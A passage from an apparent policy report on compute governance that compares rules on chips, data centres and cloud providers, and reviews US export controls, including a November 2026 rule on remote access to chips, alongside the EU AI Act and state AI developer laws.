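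They also write mainly about treaties between rival states, and think that focusing on data centres may be enough for domestic rules. This seems right for the largest American developers, which can't easily hide billion-dollar sites and have many employees who could report a secret one. Even for treaties, they recommend monitoring both chips and data centres.

### Chips and sites on the six tests

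The table scores each kind of rule by what it could do with methods that are ready now or should be within about a year. The last column shows what a cloud provider would still have to supply.

| Test | Rules on chips | Rules on sites | What needs a cloud provider's records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Strong for new American chips, whoever uses them; misses Huawei's chips and smuggled ones | Strong for large sites; weak for clusters of a few thousand chips | Nothing, since both rules include self-supply |
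| Visibility | Medium: buyer, quantity and soon location | Medium: capacity and number of chips | Who rents the chips, for how long and for what |
| Power to stop | Strong before delivery; almost none afterwards | Strong before construction; later only by shutting down part or all of a site | Finding the machines that one customer is using |
| Difficulty of evasion | Medium: smugglers charge more, but developers can rent abroad | Medium against companies; weak against states | Detecting developers that rent abroad |
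| Jurisdiction | Strong on paper: American law follows the chips abroad | Strong at home; none abroad without an agreement | Nothing at home; foreign providers' cooperation abroad |
| Burden on legitimate users | Low for location checks; higher for returns and inspections | Low for a register; high for frequent inspections | The cost of keeping and sharing the records |

Rules on chips and data centres clearly cover more compute than a rule on rental. At the end of 2025, a rule on rented chips would have covered a little over 40 per cent of the five leading developers' compute. A register of large sites would have covered most of it, including Google's and xAI's own machines. A rule on chip sales would cover as much only if it included in-house chips such as TPUs.

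Chip rules reach further across borders than site rules. Epoch AI estimates that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the US, so an American site register would miss more than a quarter of the world's total. American export rules can apply to chips in other countries, but inspectors and police still need those countries' help.

Evading a sales control costs money, though perhaps not enough to deter it. Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips could sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. A developer that can't buy chips legally may find it cheaper and much safer to rent the same chips in Malaysia than to smuggle them.

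Chip rules depend most on cloud providers when the chips are rented out. If officials made limits on renting a condition of a chip sale, as Avellar and Grunewald suggest, they could check compliance only through the provider's bills and usage logs. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US needs customer checks to learn how China uses its compute. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) likewise proposes combining a worldwide chip register with checks on the people who use the chips.

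When a company uses its own data centres, regulators have no independent cloud provider to ask. An inspector at one of Google's data centres could count the TPUs and, without any figures from Google, calculate the most training they could have done. To find out whether the TPUs trained Gemini or answered search queries, the inspector would need Google's own records or monitoring equipment that Google could not control.

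## What have governments asked of cloud providers, chip sellers and developers?

Most of governments' binding limits on compute apply to chip sellers, and most of their binding safety duties apply to developers. Cloud providers faced little more than proposals until November 2026, when the United States began requiring licences for foreign data centres that rent large amounts of American computing power to Chinese companies. That rule is meant to keep compute from a rival state. No measure now in force requires a cloud provider to check or report an American developer's training run.

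### What the chip controls left open

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences for exports of advanced AI chips to China. Its Bureau of Industry and Security updated the controls a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). In *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, the Washington think tank CSIS lists restricting China's access to these chips as the first of three reasons for both sets of rules.

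Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send the chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, even if the chips go somewhere else. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) explains that the Bureau confirmed in May 2026 that the requirement still applied, after companies had asked.

A Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia therefore needed a licence to buy restricted chips, but could rent the same chips from a Malaysian company without one. The Bureau had advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Export law had developed around goods that cross borders, and renting out chips does not move them.

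Reuters found an example in Chinese procurement documents in 2024. Shenzhen University had spent 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) through a Chinese intermediary on an Amazon cloud account with access to Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips. Nvidia would have needed a licence to sell the university either chip. But the arrangement involved no smuggling, and under the Bureau's reading of the law, providing access to the chips was not an export. Amazon said that it complied with American law.

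A control on sales could not have caught this, because Nvidia could see only its lawful sale to Amazon. Amazon was in a position to ask who was using the machines, but no rule required it to refuse them service.

The Shenzhen case involved very little computing. At the $6.88 per H100-hour that Amazon charged in 2026, $28,000 buys about 4,000 chip-hours, or three weeks on one eight-chip server. Running at 40 per cent of peak speed, the server would perform roughly 6 × 10^21 FLOP in that time, less than a thousandth of the EU's threshold. The case is good evidence of a legal gap, but it doesn't show that anyone used the gap to train a large model.

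Megaspeed, the Singapore company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, is better evidence of scale. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that it supplies computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia. This rental business was generally lawful, whether or not Megaspeed also diverted chips to China.

#### The diffusion rule and its withdrawal

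In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued a much broader control, the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have sorted countries into tiers. The US and its closest allies would have faced few limits, while exports to embargoed countries would generally have been refused. Most other countries would each have been allowed about 50,000 H100s over three years, although companies that met security conditions could have obtained more. The rule would also have required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.

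The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* also contained a warning for cloud providers. Its list of "red flags" that should make a company investigate included renting out computing to help a foreign entity train a model whose weights the rule controlled. This was a first step towards treating a rental as a possible way to export a model.

Companies were due to comply with most of the rule from 15 May 2025. That month, after protests from industry and American allies, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Nvidia had argued that the rule would weaken America's competitiveness. The rule remained in the regulations until November 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the uncertainty this caused about which older requirements still applied.

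In January 2026 the administration relaxed part of the control on direct sales. The Bureau of Industry and Security had previously presumed that it would refuse licences to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this presumption with case-by-case review, subject to conditions. PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* reports that exporters must list any intended cloud users in China and several other countries, and verify the customer checks. The conditions on chip sales had thus begun to cover some of what a rule on cloud providers would cover.

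### Early attempts to give cloud providers duties

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 applied to developers, owners of large clusters and cloud providers. Developers had to report training runs above the order's thresholds, along with safety-test results and the measures protecting the models' weights. Anyone who acquired or owned a cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second had to report its location and capacity. That is about 100,000 H100s at peak speed, enough to reach 10^26 FLOP in a month. The cluster rule would have applied to companies that used their own machines, such as xAI at Colossus, as well as those that rented them out.

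The order required Commerce to write a rule for cloud providers, and the department proposed one in January 2024. It would have required American providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and of the people who owned them, and to make sure that foreign resellers did the same. Providers would also have had 15 days to report any foreign customer that trained a large model with the potential to help cyberattackers. These duties would not have covered American customers, so Microsoft would not have had to report on OpenAI. Rhodium Group's *Shut Out* describes such measures as partly intended to keep Chinese entities from using data centres with advanced chips to train large models.

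President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before Commerce had finished this rule or a second one, proposed in September 2024, that would have required developers and cluster owners to report every quarter. The revocation removed the basis for the reports on AI training but not for the identity checks, which also rested on an order Trump signed in January 2021, at the end of his first term.

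#### California's SB 1047

SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024, came closest to putting a safety duty on cloud providers. It defined a large cluster as the executive order did, by a capacity of 10^20 operations a second. When a customer rented enough of one to train a model above 10^26 FLOP at a cost of more than $100 million, the operator would have had to:

- record who the customer was, how it paid and what it wanted the machines for;
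- assess whether it intended to train such a model;
- log the internet addresses and times of access;
- keep records for the state's attorney general;
- be able to shut down everything the customer was running.

SB 1047's duties on cloud providers applied regardless of the customer's nationality, so Oracle would have had to check OpenAI, which the federal proposal did not require. But these duties applied only when there was a customer, so they would not have covered Google's training of Gemini or xAI's work at Colossus. SB 1047 covered those companies through separate duties on developers, including having a safety plan and being able to shut down their own models.

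Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. His objection was to compute thresholds rather than to the choice of cloud providers. Still, the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, left out the cluster duties when he proposed a narrower law the next year.

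#### Bills in Congress

The Remote Access Security Act would directly address the 2009 advice. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) explains that the Act would let the Bureau control foreigners' use of restricted items through the internet or the cloud. The Act would not itself ban any rental, and the Bureau would still have to decide which rentals need a licence.

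The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026. A Senate version has two Republican and two Democratic sponsors, but the Act was still not law in mid-November. It lapses if the Senate doesn't pass it before this Congress ends in January 2027. The trade lawyer Scott Wise (2026), in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, expects cloud companies to need better customer checks and records of individual transactions.

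The Cloud Security Act, a June 2026 bill, would allow cloud providers to make reports but not require them to. This might help a provider that wants to report a suspicious customer but fears legal trouble. It also avoids some of the constitutional problems that Lu sees in forcing providers to search customers' data. But a voluntary scheme is weakest when a provider has the most to lose by reporting a customer, as Amazon or Google would by reporting Anthropic.

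### The November 2026 rule on remote access

On 16 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect three days later. The rule amends the existing export regulations and needed no new Act. It calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". It uses "super intelligence" where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence" because a presidential order changed the official term.

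The licence requirement applies to the chips, not to the rental contract. Anyone who exports advanced chips, or transfers them within or between foreign countries, needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to supply a "significant" volume of computing to a company based in China, Macau or another embargoed country. A company based elsewhere counts too if its ultimate parent is in one of those places. In American export law, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller can't avoid the requirement by not asking how the chips will be used.

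"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 does about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 16,000. The threshold in H100s is therefore

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 chips

At 40 per cent of peak speed, 750 H100s would take almost 13 months to reach 10^25 FLOP and more than ten years to reach 10^26. The threshold is low enough to cover customers far smaller than any developer of the largest models.

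#### How it would apply to one data centre

Suppose a Malaysian company orders 5,000 H100s and plans to rent 2,000 of them to a Chinese developer.

1. The seller needs a licence because the chips are going to Malaysia. The rule adds this requirement for Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it describes as having a higher than normal risk of diversion.
2. The planned rental is a second reason for a licence, since 2,000 chips is well above the threshold. The Bureau will decide such applications case by case.
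3. The seller and the Malaysian company must both investigate their customers, including any indirect ownership or control from an embargoed country.
4. If the Malaysian company had planned to serve only local banks but took on the Chinese developer a year later, it would need a licence at that point, although the chips had never left the building.
5. If it was already serving the Chinese developer when the rule came out, it has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

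The fourth step is the biggest change because its duty stays with whoever operates the chips, whereas a chip seller's responsibility used to diminish soon after delivery. According to Morrison Foerster, the duty applies even if the operator had no part in the original sale, and even if the American chips are inside a server made elsewhere.

#### Exemptions and gaps

Companies with American headquarters don't need the new country licence for the five countries if the required reports are filed. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, says the reports are monthly. The exemption applies only to the country licence. An American cloud company could therefore ship chips to its own data centre in Malaysia without that licence, but the text doesn't similarly exempt it if it rents them to a Chinese developer.

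The other exemption is for commercial recommender systems, the programs that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. This exemption may be hard to police because companies train recommender systems on the same chips as language models. The classifiers that Rahman and Tajdari tested separate training from other work, but they don't identify which kind of model is being trained. An operator might have to rely on its customer to say.

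In another respect, the rule requires less of the operator than a safety threshold would. It covers both training and running models, so the operator doesn't need to tell them apart. The operator needs to know only who the customer is and how many chips the customer can use, the two things a cloud provider can establish most easily.

A Chinese developer might try to rent just under 750 chips at each of several sites. Five such sites could reach 10^25 FLOP in about 11 weeks if the developer could connect them well enough. The Bureau anticipated this and counts data centres that share work and data over a network as one ("linked data centres"). It is unclear how an operator would know that a customer had linked the operator's machines to a competitor's.

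Shenzhen University's purchase would still fall far below the threshold. The rule also seems not to cover chips that stay in the US, because renting them to a foreigner doesn't export or transfer them abroad. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes the Remote Access Security Act as bringing some foreign use of computing hosted in the US under export control, so the Act would still extend the controls if it passed.

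#### What supporters and industry say

Supporters argue that forbidding the sale of chips makes little sense if renting them is allowed. Michael Lawler, the New York Republican who introduced the Remote Access Security Act, told Congress that the cloud gave China "a real tool to sidestep" the controls. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, said in its *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the rule would help protect America's lead in AI. The Institute for Security and Technology had already called cloud access "a path of least resistance" for buyers who could not import chips.

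The argument for treating bought and rented chips consistently is strong, because a training run produces the same model either way and a developer who rents can take the weights home on a hard drive. The argument would be stronger if the US refused all sales of such chips to Chinese companies, but since January 2026 a Chinese company has been able to apply to buy H200s and install them in China. The administration requires a licence for both buying and renting, so how much compute reaches Chinese developers will depend on how many licences it grants.

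The Bureau is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, so industry's full response is not yet known. Morrison Foerster, which advises companies on these rules, expects the threshold and how linked sites are counted to be key issues. An operator with several connected data centres may have to separate the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest. The firm also calls some of the Bureau's statements about earlier rentals "significant but contestable". Companies that relied on the 2009 advice have reason to worry if the government now suggests that some of those rentals were unlawful.

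Another objection is the burden on industry. Months before the release, *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers* (Wang, 2026) predicted that such restrictions would bring more compliance work for cloud companies and data centres in Southeast Asia. American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* accepts that the Remote Access Security Act and a related bill would probably hold back rival states' military and AI technology, but argues that they would probably also limit innovation in the US.

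The compliance work for any one large customer seems modest. An operator that rents out 750 H100s at $2 an hour each earns about $13 million a year and can afford to find out who owns the customer. Lost business is a more serious cost for operators that built data centres with Chinese customers in mind. They have 90 days to obtain a licence that the Bureau may refuse, and no published decisions from which to judge what it will accept.

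Enforcement is also uncertain. The Bureau says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed it to issue the text, so its officials must apply wording they did not write. Many of the operators are foreign companies outside the US. The US can threaten to cut off their future chips, and says it may penalise countries that tolerate evasion. Malaysia's trade ministry has said that the country "will not allow itself to be used to get around export controls", Tang reports, but a public statement is weaker than inspections of data centres. The rule still relies on operators to check their own customers, which was also the weakness in the Megaspeed case.

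### Developers have duties whether they rent or own

Safety laws have mostly placed duties directly on the company that develops the model. The EU's AI Act calls the developer, not the cloud company, the "provider". Since August 2025, a developer has had to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model's training compute passing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. The developer must also record how much compute it used. The Act applies to models offered in the EU, wherever they were trained. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

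California's SB 53, Wiener's successor to SB 1047, came into force in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, including compute the developer uses for later fine-tuning. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and may not punish employees who raise serious safety concerns.

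New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to developers with the same minimum revenue and shortens the time for reporting an incident to 72 hours. A first violation can cost up to $1 million. Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, takes effect the same day. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028.

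These laws apply regardless of who owns the chips. Google has the same duties for Gemini, trained on its own TPUs, as OpenAI has for a model trained on Oracle's machines. Anthropic would still have those duties if it leased chips from a company that isn't strictly a cloud provider. A rule on renting compute would have covered a little over 40 per cent of the five leading developers' compute at the end of 2025, whereas all five are large enough for the state laws to cover any model they train with more than 10^26 FLOP.

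The developer also knows what data it used, what the model can do and how the model behaved in tests, which Oracle could not learn without looking inside its customer's work. For safety rules on known American companies, the choice between cloud providers and hardware therefore matters much less than it first appears.

Cloud providers' bills can still help check what developers report. An auditor in Illinois could compare the figure OpenAI reports with its cloud providers' bills, but Google has no outside provider whose bills an auditor could use this way.

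Laws that regulate developers also miss companies that don't fit their definitions. In California, a start-up with billions of dollars from investors but hardly any sales could train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP without having to publish a framework, though some lighter duties would apply. A developer that hides its work will not report itself, but its cloud provider might notice the order for chips.

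### Denying compute and overseeing training are different aims

The export controls and the developer laws are both forms of compute governance, but they have different aims, as their thresholds show. Export controls are meant to deny compute to a rival state. The developer laws are meant to reveal what powerful models can do and to make their developers careful, on the assumption that the training will go ahead.

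| Measure | Threshold | Rough equivalent in H100s | Who counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, cluster reports | 10^20 operations a second | 100,000 chips in one cluster | Any owner |
| SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | 32,000 chips for 90 days | Any developer the state can regulate |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP | 3,200 chips for 90 days | Any developer offering the model in the EU |
| November 2026 rule | 12 million TPP | 750 chips | Customers from China, Macau and other embargoed countries |

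A safety law can set a high threshold because its drafters care about the few models that might be the most dangerous. A rule meant to deny compute to a rival needs a much lower threshold, because the rival can assemble a large amount from many small purchases. Such a rule also depends on nationality, which doesn't have to matter under a safety law. For example, the November rule requires permission for a careful Chinese developer with a thousand chips but not for a reckless American one with a million.

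Each aim also needs its own test of coverage. A rental rule that misses Gemini and Grok has a serious gap if the government wants to oversee the largest training runs. That gap hardly matters for denial, since Google and xAI are not the companies the US wants to deprive. The test for denial is how much compute Chinese developers can still get by smuggling chips, renting below the threshold or buying from Huawei.

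Several measures mixed concerns about safety with concerns about foreign access. Executive Order 14110 called for American developers to share safety test results, but for cloud providers to report only on foreign customers. The diffusion rule used 10^26 FLOP, a threshold also used in safety policy, to decide which model weights needed an export licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security says its November rule is needed partly because advanced AI could help develop weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. Safety laws address the same harms, but the rule only keeps compute from certain countries' companies and does nothing to make models safer.

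In practice, the aims of monitoring Chinese developers and denying them compute can conflict. If a provider may rent to these developers but must record what they use, the US gains some knowledge of their work. If the US refuses a licence and they move to data centres that use Huawei's chips, American officials lose both the customer records and the power to cut off supply. Huawei still makes too few chips for many developers to switch, so for now the US loses little information by denying them access.
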